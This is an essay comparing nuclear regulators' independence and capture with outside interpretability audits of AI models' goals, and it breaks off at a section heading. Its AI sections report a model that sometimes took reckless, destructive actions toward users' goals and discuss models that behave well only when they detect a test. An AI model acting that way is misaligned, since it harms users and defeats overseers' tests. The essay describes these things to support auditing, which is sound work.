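# Independence and capture of nuclear regulators as a model for auditing the internals of AI systems

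## Two nuclear regulators, and what an audit of an AI's goals would be

Nuclear regulators are government agencies that decide whether a company may build and run a nuclear plant, and that inspect the plant for as long as it operates. People who live near a reactor have to rely on the agency's word that it is safe, because the parts that matter are behind concrete and the calculations take years of training to follow. Similarly, companies that train advanced AI models publish claims about how the models behave and what they tend to pursue, and almost nobody outside those companies can check the claims against the models themselves.

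Researchers who want outside examiners for AI have looked to older industries for models, and nuclear power has one of the longest records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) are useful to compare. The NRC was in charge when a reactor at Three Mile Island melted down in 1979, and the agency still exists. NISA closed in 2012, a year after three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi under its oversight.

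### What a nuclear regulator does

The NRC divides its work into five parts: writing rules, licensing the construction and operation of plants, overseeing the plants, studying how they have run in practice, and supporting its decisions with research and hearings. The Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010) describes the country's procedure before 2011, which had typical layers of review. A plant operator applied for a licence to the industry minister, whose officials at NISA examined the site, the structure and the equipment. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, then reviewed their work. Once licensed, the operator needed separate approval of its construction plan, and the plant was inspected at each phase of building and periodically after the reactor started running. Anyone who installed a reactor without a licence risked up to three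 years in prison.

NRC inspectors check samples of a plant's equipment and work, chosen according to risk and past experience, rather than every pump and weld. Since 1977 the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at each plant, who live nearby and keep an office on the site. Specialists add 10 to 25 routine inspections per plant each year, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*. The operator also supplies statistics on its own performance every three months. The NRC publishes the inspection reports and grades the findings by colour, from green to red.

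Test results can be false even when an inspector is present. In October 2002, it emerged that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified leak tests in 1991 and 1992 on the containment, or gas-tight shell, of a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. The Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Third Review Meeting* (2004) acknowledges that government inspectors had attended the tests. Japan's regulator, NISA, suspended the reactor's operation for a year. The US regulator, the NRC, can also demand immediate action from an operator, including a shutdown.

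### The NRC and Three Mile Island

From 1954, the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both encouraged nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said through the 1960s that its safety rules were too weak. By 1974, according to the NRC's *Our History*, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs. Congress abolished the old commission. Research and development went to a new body that later became part of the Department of Energy, as the government historians Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount, and safety went to the NRC, which opened on 19 January 1975. The NRC regulates civilian reactors, nuclear materials and waste. Five commissioners lead it, outside any government department. Their independence lost most of its legal protection in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old limit on firing the heads of such agencies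 (NPR, *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*, 2026).

The agency was four years old when Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, failed. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. Control-room instruments indicated that the valve had closed. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, because the vessel was normally always full. The staff inferred from another gauge that there was plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

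Very little radiation escaped. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that some 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Public fear and distrust still grew. The plant had a licence, so regulators had failed to catch the missing gauge and the poorly prepared staff. Two weeks after the accident, the president appointed a 12-member inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

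The NRC then tightened the requirements for training and equipment, placed at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and began publishing regular assessments of each operator's performance. The industry set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The NRC credits these changes with making American reactors significantly safer, and it may well be right, though it is judging its own reforms.

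### NISA and Fukushima Daiichi

In September 1999, an accident at a small fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers. The agency that had licensed the plant was partly at fault, because it had not assessed the hazards properly. Japan created NISA in January 2001, in a general reorganisation of its ministries. About 90 of NISA's first 260 staff came from the agency that had licensed the plant, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*.

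NISA regulated power reactors and the plants that make, store and reprocess their fuel. It also oversaw safety in gas supply, explosives and mining. By 2010 about 370 of its staff worked on nuclear safety, 110 of them at nuclear sites, and Japan had 54 operating reactors. NISA belonged to the energy agency of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), even though METI promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body in the Cabinet Office, double-checked NISA's reviews.

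On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the external power supply to Fukushima Daiichi, a TEPCO plant on the Pacific coast. The tsunami that followed flooded the emergency generators and the seawater pumps. Without electricity the staff could not keep the reactors cool, and three cores were soon badly damaged. The authorities evacuated about 150,000 people.

Japan's parliament set up its own inquiry, which published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012). The investigators found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could black out the plant. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce the risk, but gave it no specific instructions to do so. The investigators blamed regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the industry's interest and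 away from the public's, though that verdict needs separate testing. They obtained some of their evidence only by using a legal power to demand documents that NISA had failed to hand over on request.

By then the agency had few defenders. World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over* attributes this to the missing tsunami precautions, accusations that NISA had encouraged companies to sway public debates, and its position within METI. In 2012 the government replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the ministry.

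### What there is to examine inside a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Its developer, the company that trains and runs it, shapes its behaviour through training rather than by writing instructions. Training repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, so that the output scores better by some measure. The finished model is mostly these weights, often hundreds of billions of them.

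When somebody types a question, the program converts each fragment of the text into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers. Each layer combines the lists with its own weights to produce new lists for the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The program computes new activations for each piece of text but uses the same weights in every conversation.

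A developer can print out every one of these numbers, a more complete view than anyone can get of the inside of a running reactor, but nobody knows what most of the numbers mean. Interpretability is the field that studies a model's internal computations to learn what the model represents and why it acts as it does.

Researchers can use one of the simpler methods to study, for example, whether a model registers that it is being tested. They record its activations on many passages that describe a test and on many similar passages that do not, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations. For any new text, they can compute how far the activations point in that direction, which gives a score for "this looks like a test" even if the model writes nothing of the kind. They can also remove that component from the activations and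 run the model again. If its behaviour changes, the direction probably helped produce the behaviour, although removing it can disturb other things too.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has used this general approach in its own safety assessments. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company's researchers searched the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, for signs that it thought it was being tested but did not say so. They then suppressed those signs to see whether it behaved differently, because a model that behaved well only when it detected a test could pass any number of tests that examine only its answers.

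Reading the results takes judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". Such analyses detect a pattern of activations that researchers have learned to associate with an idea. Calling the model "aware" because of that pattern is an interpretation, and another team might describe the same pattern differently.

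### What an interpretability audit would claim

In an interpretability audit, an auditor examines a model's internals to learn what goals the model has, and must report on the examination. This requires white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and activations. An auditor with black-box access can only ask the model questions and read its answers. A "goal" here means a steady tendency to push towards one kind of outcome across many situations, and it need not involve wishes or feelings.

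A favourable audit might conclude that a model has no hidden aim that conflicts with its stated commitments. Anthropic has already published a similar conclusion about its own model, in a February 2026 report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work it was given. According to the report's central claim, quoted in a review by METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, Anthropic had drawn on simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of early use and outside testing, and had "found no evidence of" dangerous goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, has a more categorical section heading, "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals".

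How much those two wordings differ depends on how good the search was. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in ten of a certain type has a hidden aim and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches nine hidden aims in ten, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden aim from 10% to about 1%. If it catches three in ten, the report would contain the same sentence, but the chance would fall only to about 7%.

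Researchers estimate the catch rate by planting an aim in a model and seeing whether auditors can find it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes one such exercise, run by Anthropic's staff. *AuditBench* (2026) is a standard set of models with planted behaviours for comparing auditing techniques. Planted aims may be easier or harder to find than any that arise in ordinary training, so estimating the catch rate requires expert judgement.

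### A finding that the public cannot check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors who can see non-public material, including model internals, and publish conclusions that others can rely on. It argues that having developers publish everything would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret. Meanwhile, the people who bear the consequences of AI systems have little ability to scrutinise or contest them.

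Early versions of this arrangement already exist. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the sabotage report for its review, while the public got one with passages removed. METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In its original review, METR (2026), which had again seen non-public material, judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion. Outsiders cannot check the full evidence to see who is right, so they have to weigh what each organisation knows, what each stands to gain, and how much METR got to see. METR depends on Anthropic for that access. When it agreed later in 2026 to investigate several security incidents involving Claude, its access came from a contract with the company.

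The neighbours of Fukushima Daiichi were in much the same position, except that the 2011 disaster eventually tested the regulator's assurances. In the ten years before, Japan had no major reactor accident, which was equally consistent with a competent agency and a lucky one. Anyone who wanted to judge NISA could read official descriptions of it, but NISA had prepared them. In the 2010 national report, six months before the tsunami, the Government of Japan described the agency's staff and money as sufficient. The 2004 edition had called its functions "substantially separated" from the promotion of nuclear power. But the Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011), written three months after the disaster, described the ministry's influence on NISA as strong in practice.

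AI auditors would have a further handicap, because there is no agreed unit for measuring a model's goals. A nuclear inspector can compare a leak rate with a limit, and another inspector can repeat the measurement. An AI audit would therefore depend more on the person who reports the finding, and on whatever gives that person the means and motive to report it honestly.

An examiner is trustworthy if its reports deserve belief, and credible if people believe them. The public may distrust a sound agency or trust a weak one for years. Reactors and AI models therefore raise the same two questions. What legal position, funding, staff and access to evidence does an examiner need for its reports to deserve belief? And what would lead people who cannot check those reports to believe them?

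## What independence is, and how the US commission had it and lost it

An examiner's legal position is the easiest of its requirements to check, because anybody can read the statute. But people call a regulator "independent" for different reasons. It may be independent of the industry, so that companies cannot steer what it examines or concludes. It may be independent of the government department that promotes the industry. It may be independent of elected leaders, so that a president or prime minister cannot dictate a decision or punish the person who made it. Or it may have its own evidence, while other regulators depend on what the operator gives them. The Hamaoka fraud in Japan later exposed the weakness of depending on operators for evidence.

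An agency can be independent in one way but not in another. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had five commissioners whom the president could dismiss only for specified faults. On paper, it was about as independent of the White House as the NRC later was. But it had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and protecting its commissioners from dismissal did not resolve that conflict.

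Article 8 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty on the subject, commits each member country to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The article does not mention presidents or prime ministers. The national reports in which Japan described NISA favourably were its accounts of its compliance with this treaty.

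Under the broader safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), governments should shield the regulator from "entities having responsibilities or interests that could unduly influence its decision making". Katy Huff, who used to run the US Energy Department's nuclear office, and two other nuclear engineers quote that wording in Scientific American's *Killing a Nuclear Watchdog's Independence Threatens Disaster*. They argue that a president whose policy is to expand nuclear power has such an interest. If they are right, a regulator that takes orders from that president cannot be independent of the industry's promoters.

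Formal independence means legal protections such as fixed terms and limits on dismissal, while actual independence is the ability to reach and publish unwelcome findings. The statute of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American stock markets, has no clause protecting its members from dismissal, but that was generally no bar to the agency's independence, as Justice Neil Gorsuch notes in a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Conversely, a commissioner whom nobody can dismiss may still defer to the industry.

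### What Congress built in 1974

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the old commission. Congress was content to leave the promotion of nuclear energy under the president, but it wanted others to set safety standards and grant licences, because those decisions had gone badly when mixed with politics and industry pressure, according to law professor Jud Mathews's essay *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

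The Act calls both of the old commission's successors "independent". In his essay *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Adam Stein, a nuclear analyst at the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, quotes it as calling the promoter an "independent executive agency" and the NRC an "independent regulatory commission". An independent executive agency is only outside the big departments, and its head answers to the president. An independent regulatory commission had further protections.

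The first was its size, with five commissioners sharing the authority. The president nominates them with the Senate's consent. They need at least three members to do business and a majority to decide. Only they can issue a reactor licence, so an official who wanted an unsafe plant approved would have to win over several people.

Commissioners serve for five years, and one term ends each year. A new president therefore inherits a commission that earlier presidents mostly chose, and can change it only gradually. At most three commissioners may belong to the same party, so in a full commission at least two members have no party reason to keep quiet about a bad decision by the other three.

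For-cause protection was meant to stop a president from overriding these safeguards. The president could dismiss a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but not for disagreeing. The Supreme Court had upheld the same clause for another agency in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, reasoning that someone who holds office at another person's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". Without the clause, a president can cut a five-year term short or remove the other party's commissioners.

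The commission's rules were also final once the commissioners had voted to adopt them. A participant made this point at a private meeting of former commissioners and senior NRC staff at Columbia University in February 2026, which Bowen and Ponangi (2026) summarise in *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*.

### The executive orders of 2025

The NRC first lost the final say over its rules. On 18 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which extended White House review to the independent agencies. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that had reviewed other agencies' rules for decades, would now review the NRC's too. Camacho (2026) reports in *How the NRC lost its independence* that a draft became public only after the office and the NRC had agreed on the text. The NRC told Camacho that the president would decide if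 they could not agree.

One former official at the Columbia meeting read the law differently. Each commissioner has one vote and the chair cannot overrule a majority, so the White House cannot get a rule passed that the majority rejects. But Bowen and Ponangi report that the official was unsure how a real clash would end, and expected the public never to hear of it because the negotiation takes place in private.

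The review has extended to minor matters, including certificates for fuel storage casks and the annual rule that sets licence fees. It has also delayed a draft rule on fusion power, which the commissioners were ready to publish in May 2025. The draft went to the White House in July and was still there the following February.

Executive Order 14300, from May 2025, applied only to the NRC. It criticised the agency for failing to approve commercial reactors in recent decades. It told the NRC to reorganise, revise its regulations wholesale, and decide on new designs within 18 months, though the reforms were also to preserve the country's reputation for nuclear safety. Under the order, the NRC received a representative of DOGE, the cost-cutting office Elon Musk once led. Adam Blake, the founder of a solar energy company, took the post.

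Camacho's reporting suggests that the Department of Energy gained influence by this route. One of its legal advisers sat on a steering committee that proposed reforms to the commissioners. Three people said that at a White House meeting in mid-2025, the president's head of personnel made clear to Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, that the energy secretary was in charge. Caputo resigned that summer, citing family reasons, but others said she left in protest or to avoid being fired. Two Energy Department officials said that Blake had not told commissioners how to vote on any specific item.

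Most of these sources are anonymous, and some have reason to resent the changes. If they are right, the department that promotes nuclear power had regained authority over the regulator without any change to the 1974 Act. That would put the NRC closer to the position of NISA, which was part of Japan's industry ministry.

### Hanson's dismissal and the "rubber stamp"

On Friday 13 June 2025, the White House emailed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to say that his position was terminated. He had four years left in his term and had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce. The following Monday, he announced that the president had removed him "without cause, contrary to existing law". No president had fired an NRC commissioner since the agency opened in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear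 Regulatory Commission*.

One dismissal can affect the people who stay. A former official at the Columbia meeting said that colleagues throughout the agency had felt a chilling effect, and warned that commissioners might push back less against the White House. Another worried that staff would stop expecting their managers to support them. Both know the agency well and their fears are plausible, but they are hard to confirm because commissioners who keep quiet leave little evidence of it.

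Earlier that June, a meeting had taken place that both sides still describe differently. Trump's orders envisaged that the Energy and Defense departments would test new reactors, and that the NRC would then review the same designs less intensively for commercial use. David Wright, the NRC's chair at the time, discussed this with Blake and three Energy Department officials. Wright later told senators that one of them, the legal adviser Seth Cohen, had said the NRC would in effect "rubber-stamp" whatever the two departments approved. Wright said he had replied, "We don't rubber-stamp anything at the NRC." (Stein's essay attributes the remark to Blake.)

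Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Wright had mischaracterised it. According to this person, Cohen proposed adding NRC staff to the Energy Department's own process so that both agencies could review a design at the same time. Rubber-stamping would mean accepting somebody else's conclusion, but NRC staff who joined the tests early might just see the evidence sooner.

The later procedures fit the milder account. Under guidance from January 2026, NRC staff may observe the departments' work with a developer and ask questions. In October the agency finished a rule that lets applicants submit test data from those projects. According to the NRC's statement, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still prove that they meet every requirement and identify any difference in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial one.

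Stephen Burns, a former chair of the NRC, called the January guidance a "good thing", but said the real test would be what the agency does with designs that another department has already approved. That seems right, because the rule preserves the NRC's formal duty to judge for itself, but nobody can tell from the text whether its reviewers would dare to reject such a design.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

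Hanson's dismissal was hard to reconcile with the 1935 precedent. A year later, on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that precedent, ruling for the president by six votes to three in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had dismissed one of the FTC's commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without alleging any fault. He told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

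Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one president. Presidents can't carry out the laws alone, so they need officers to help. Roberts reasoned that these officers must answer to the president because they use the president's power, and that they do so only if the president can dismiss them at will. He found support in the debates of the first Congress in 1789.

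The rest of the argument was about what counts as executive power. In 1935 the justices had upheld the FTC's protection on the theory that its work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. Roberts held that later cases had abandoned this theory. An agency executes the law when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes them to court, and the FTC does all three.

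The ruling did not cover the NRC, whose dismissal clause is still law, but few lawyers expect the clause to offer much protection. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell (2026) said the NRC performs "precisely the kind of functions" that the majority assigned to the president. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, named the NRC among the agencies likely to come under presidential control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) a little more cautiously describes clauses like the NRC's as on "precarious legal footing".

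The justices treated the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, differently. Roberts wrote that it may belong to a distinct tradition beginning with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy in the republic's early decades without full presidential control. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, five justices refused to let Trump remove the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook while her lawsuit continued. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the majority placed the Federal Reserve among bodies that do not exercise executive power. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) emphasises the narrower point that the administration had not given Cook a chance to argue her case.

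This exception depends on the central bank's historical predecessors, so it is little help to an agency that Congress created in 1974, however dangerous or technical its work. Sotomayor asked why the reasons for keeping politics out of interest rates should not apply to anything else. The majority left open the status of bodies that only investigate and report, which matters for how Congress might design a US body to audit AI models.

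The NRC's remaining protections depend on the president's restraint. In February 2026 the commission had five members, three Republicans and two Democrats, in line with the 1974 design. But three members are enough for a quorum, so a president could dismiss both members of the other party, leave their seats empty, and still have a commission able to issue licences. Something similar has happened at the FTC, where only two Republicans remained. Congress could make this harder by requiring more than a bare majority for important votes, an option the Congressional Research Service mentions, but the commission would then make decisions more slowly or not at all.

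### The case for presidential control

The majority thought voters gained the most from presidential control. When a president controls an agency and it does badly, Roberts wrote, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Spreading power among unelected officials makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. In his view, protecting an agency from the president also does not remove politics from it, and often just makes it more obedient to Congress.

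Gorsuch gave the example of William Humphrey, the commissioner at the centre of the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former congressman who seems to have owed his place on the FTC largely to party loyalty, and perhaps also to his connections with timber companies that the agency had investigated. The Supreme Court held that President Roosevelt could not fire him over policy. For-cause protection can therefore shelter an official who is too close to the industry, as well as one who stands up to it. Gorsuch also worried about his own side's victory, because presidents would now control the broad rule-making powers that Congress had given these agencies when it believed they were independent.

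The accountability argument works best for choices about priorities, such as how quickly to license reactors or how much risk to accept for cheaper power, because voters are entitled to a say in those. It works less well for findings of fact, such as whether a cooling system will survive an earthquake. Reactors also run for decades, and one of the former officials at Columbia pointed out that if today's decisions lead to a safety problem under a later president, the people who made them will have left the government and will not have to answer for them.

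Stein argues on more practical grounds that the NRC never had full independence from politicians and does not need it. Presidents have picked commissioners to tighten the rules, to loosen them, or to stop progress on a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. The White House budget office approves the agency's spending requests. Congress once forced the commission to drop a policy on risks that the agency considered too small to regulate.

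Stein's best example is from 2011, when four commissioners complained to President Obama's chief of staff that the chair, Gregory Jaczko, was intimidating the staff. The White House left Jaczko in place for another seven months while quietly pressing him to resign. Stein also thinks presidents have too rarely used their power to dismiss commissioners. After Congress ordered reforms in 2019, commissioners took an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, against an internal standard of 18 to 60 days, and no commissioner lost a seat over the delays.

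On this view, the NRC does need independence from the industry and checks within the agency. The staff carry out safety evaluations largely without the commissioners. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of technical experts, reviews licence applications separately and gives its advice in public.

Much of this is hard to dispute, but Stein does not distinguish between the power to appoint commissioners and the power to dismiss them. Appointing a commissioner lets a president influence the agency once, before the new member has seen the cases, while the power to dismiss can influence every vote after that. Stein also wrote in 2025, before *Slaughter*, and relied on the internal checks surviving. By July 2026, a bill to scale down the advisory committee was before Congress, as Patteson (2026) reported in *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*.

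Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chair of the NRC in January 2026, has defended the agency's closeness to the administration. He told an energy conference in June that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). He said that the NRC shared the president's aim of faster licensing, that the country needed the power, and that the safety mission was not suffering. He has a fair point on speed, since Congress has also asked for faster reviews and a slow review is not necessarily more honest. The harder case would be a reactor whose reviewers needed longer than 18 months or concluded that it should not be built.

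### What had changed by December 2026

The pace and scale of the agency's work have changed. In a letter to Nieh that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, Democratic legislators Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. That month the NRC also proposed to overhaul its licensing and oversight rules, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

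The agency has also issued permits quickly. *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* (August, 2026) reports that on 9 November it allowed construction of a four-reactor plant in Texas, the third advanced reactor project it had cleared in 2026. Its staff had finished the safety review a month early. Presidential pressure may not fully explain this speed. Judi Greenwald, who runs a think tank that supports nuclear innovation, told Camacho that the NRC was already getting faster before the administration stepped in.

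Radiation limits offer the clearest sign of influence on the content of the rules. For decades, American nuclear plants have had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal maximum. The Energy Department dropped this principle for its own sites in January 2026, and the energy secretary signed a memo stating that the move was meant to advance the department's discussions with the NRC about relaxing its standards. In July the NRC proposed replacing the principle with fixed dose thresholds. This sequence is consistent with the NRC following the lead of the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. But the industry had long argued that the old standard was needlessly strict, and the commissioners may have agreed on the merits.

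Harm to safety is still a prediction. Huff and her co-authors wrote in Scientific American that the February 2025 order put the country on the fastest path to a nuclear accident. Mathews argues in The Regulatory Review that an accident is now more likely unless the industry, insurers and Congress do more. Neither essay identifies a reactor that the NRC approved against its own staff's safety findings, and the former officials at Columbia don't either. One of those officials expected no immediate danger but thought that today's decisions could cause trouble later.

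Outsiders would have difficulty finding such a case if one existed. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, told Camacho that White House review hides the intermediate steps of a decision, so nobody can know how much political influence went into it. Murray and Kaptur asked Nieh for documents that might show this influence, including formal dissents by NRC staff, letters from the advisory committee and the commissioners' votes. They also asked what would make the agency restore a safety requirement it had removed. Their party won control of Congress in November and, from January 2027, will chair the committees that oversee the NRC. The Texas plant needs a second licence before it can operate, and its owners have not yet committed to building it.

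## What regulatory capture is, tested on Japan before Fukushima

The dispute over the NRC is mostly about the influence of presidents and the department that promotes nuclear power. In Japan, a parliamentary inquiry accused NISA of giving way to the power companies. It is easy to accuse any examiner of capture when its findings suit the company it examines, and critics will no doubt accuse AI auditors of it too. The accusation means little unless the critics can say what evidence would disprove it.

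### From Stigler to a stricter test

The idea is older than the term. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways. Olney thought the commission could be "of great use to the railroads" because it satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising very little, and he expected it to take the railways' view more as it got older. The letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected this to happen, as Carpenter and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), though scholars have often quoted it as evidence that the railways captured the commission.

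The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in a 1971 article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was thinking of firms that want rules to keep competitors out, and his examples included weight limits for lorries and occupational licensing. Although the article is now closely associated with the phrase "regulatory capture", it never uses it, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

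Stigler also advised researchers to infer the real purpose of a policy from its effects, by working out who gained and lost. But another economist, Roger Noll, warned that a search for winners is virtually certain to find some, whatever the reason for the policy. If NISA's leniency saved TEPCO money, that alone does not show that TEPCO caused the leniency.

Carpenter and Moss therefore reserve the word "capture" for regulation that moves repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, because the industry intended this and acted to achieve it. Anyone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest that other people can dispute and might refute, and show that policy departed from it in the industry's favour. Showing that the industry had a motive is not enough. They must also show that its deliberate efforts were effective enough to explain an appreciable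 part of the departure.

An industry may seek weaker regulation rather than more of it, as Stigler expected it to. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when firms get the rules weakened or get officials to enforce them less. They call capture weak if the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, and strong if the public would do better to abolish the regulation or start again with a new agency.

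New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding, and notes that Carpenter and Moss more or less concede in a footnote that no case satisfies it without controversy. Their nearest candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control entry to the American airline market, but even there they find capture hard to prove. A regulator may still have been badly compromised even if it meets only part of the definition.

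### Failings that look like capture

An incompetent regulator misses dangers because it does not understand them. Some of its mistakes should hurt the industry, such as expensive demands that achieve nothing. If nearly all the mistakes favour the companies, incompetence alone is a poor explanation, although officials who know less than the companies may also be easier to influence.

A regulator may also agree with the industry because it has weighed the evidence and reached the same view. It should then change its mind when the evidence changes. Under political direction, officials may go easy on companies because ministers want the plants to run, and they would do so even if the companies never lobbied anybody.

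The hardest case is what James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, calls cultural capture. After years of dealing with the same companies, regulators come to share their assumptions and vocabulary and struggle to imagine another approach. They may sincerely deny this because they haven't noticed it. Carpenter and Moss accept the idea but apply the same standard of evidence. For them, a change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harms the public and the firms deliberately worked to produce it.

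### A regulator inside the industry ministry

Japan's own rules define the public interest precisely enough to test. In September 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, the advisory body that double-checked NISA's reviews, issued a new guide to earthquake safety. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022), the guide required a plant's safety functions to survive any tsunami that experts could reasonably expect during its lifetime, even an extremely rare one. This was the official standard, and NISA told the operators to reassess their existing plants against it, though an economist might object that such protection costs more than it is worth.

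If a plant did not meet the technical standards, the industry minister could order the operator to repair, alter or move the equipment, or to stop using it. NISA did the safety work that such an order would be based on. The minister was also in charge of promoting nuclear power and supervising the electricity business.

The parliamentary inquiry, known in English as NAIIC, thought this arrangement gave TEPCO much of its influence. It wrote in its official report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, that TEPCO's pressure on regulators got its force from the company's close relationship with METI. NISA's dealings with the companies were part of that larger relationship.

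NISA's position created an obvious conflict of interest, but the agency could also have been following political direction. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Japanese politicians, officials and business leaders pursued nuclear power together as a national policy. A NISA official who was lenient towards TEPCO may simply have been doing what the ministry wanted. To establish capture, the inquiry needed evidence of what the companies did.

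### Rules that the operators helped to write

A station blackout is the loss of all mains and generator power, which disabled the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi. In 1993 the Nuclear Safety Commission held that operators did not have to plan for a long blackout, reasoning that a blackout was improbable and that the plants could withstand one well enough. NAIIC found that the commission had the operators write this justification.

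The English summary of the inquiry attributes the episode to NISA, but the Japanese text attributes it to the Nuclear Safety Commission. The National Diet of Japan states at the front of the English edition that the Japanese version prevails wherever the two differ. One of the most damaging findings therefore concerns a sister agency's conduct eight years before NISA existed. It counts against NISA mainly because NISA left the gap open for another ten years.

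In this case, the regulator asked the companies to justify an exemption that would benefit them, then presented their reasoning as its own. Regulators can reasonably ask companies for technical arguments, since the companies know their own plants best, but this conduct is hard to describe as honest agreement.

The commission had taken a similar approach to severe accidents, which exceed what a plant was designed to handle and badly damage the core. In 1991 one of its panels left the precautions to the operators' "technical competency" and "expertise", without detailed regulation. According to the National Diet of Japan, the operators then planned only for causes inside the plant, such as human error, and ignored earthquakes and tsunamis. Some of the emergency equipment was less robust than the equipment for normal operation. The commission also knew that Japan had provided for only three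 of the five layers of protection in the IAEA's scheme.

The clearest evidence of deliberate industry pressure comes from 2010, when regulators were beginning to favour binding rules on severe accidents, which other countries already had. The operators lobbied aggressively to slow this down through their trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. According to NAIIC, they worried that new rules might force them to modify existing reactors, which would interrupt operation, and might help opponents who sued to close the reactors. A regulator's demand for safety improvements would have weakened a company's claim in court that its plant was safe.

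Another of the inquiry's examples is better explained by excessive secrecy or neglect than by capture. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered every American plant to prepare equipment and training for a total loss of power. NISA learned about these measures, known by their paragraph number, B.5.b, but did not tell the Japanese operators about them, so TEPCO could hardly have lobbied against them. NAIIC concluded that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed the measures on and TEPCO had acted.

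### The tsunami warnings

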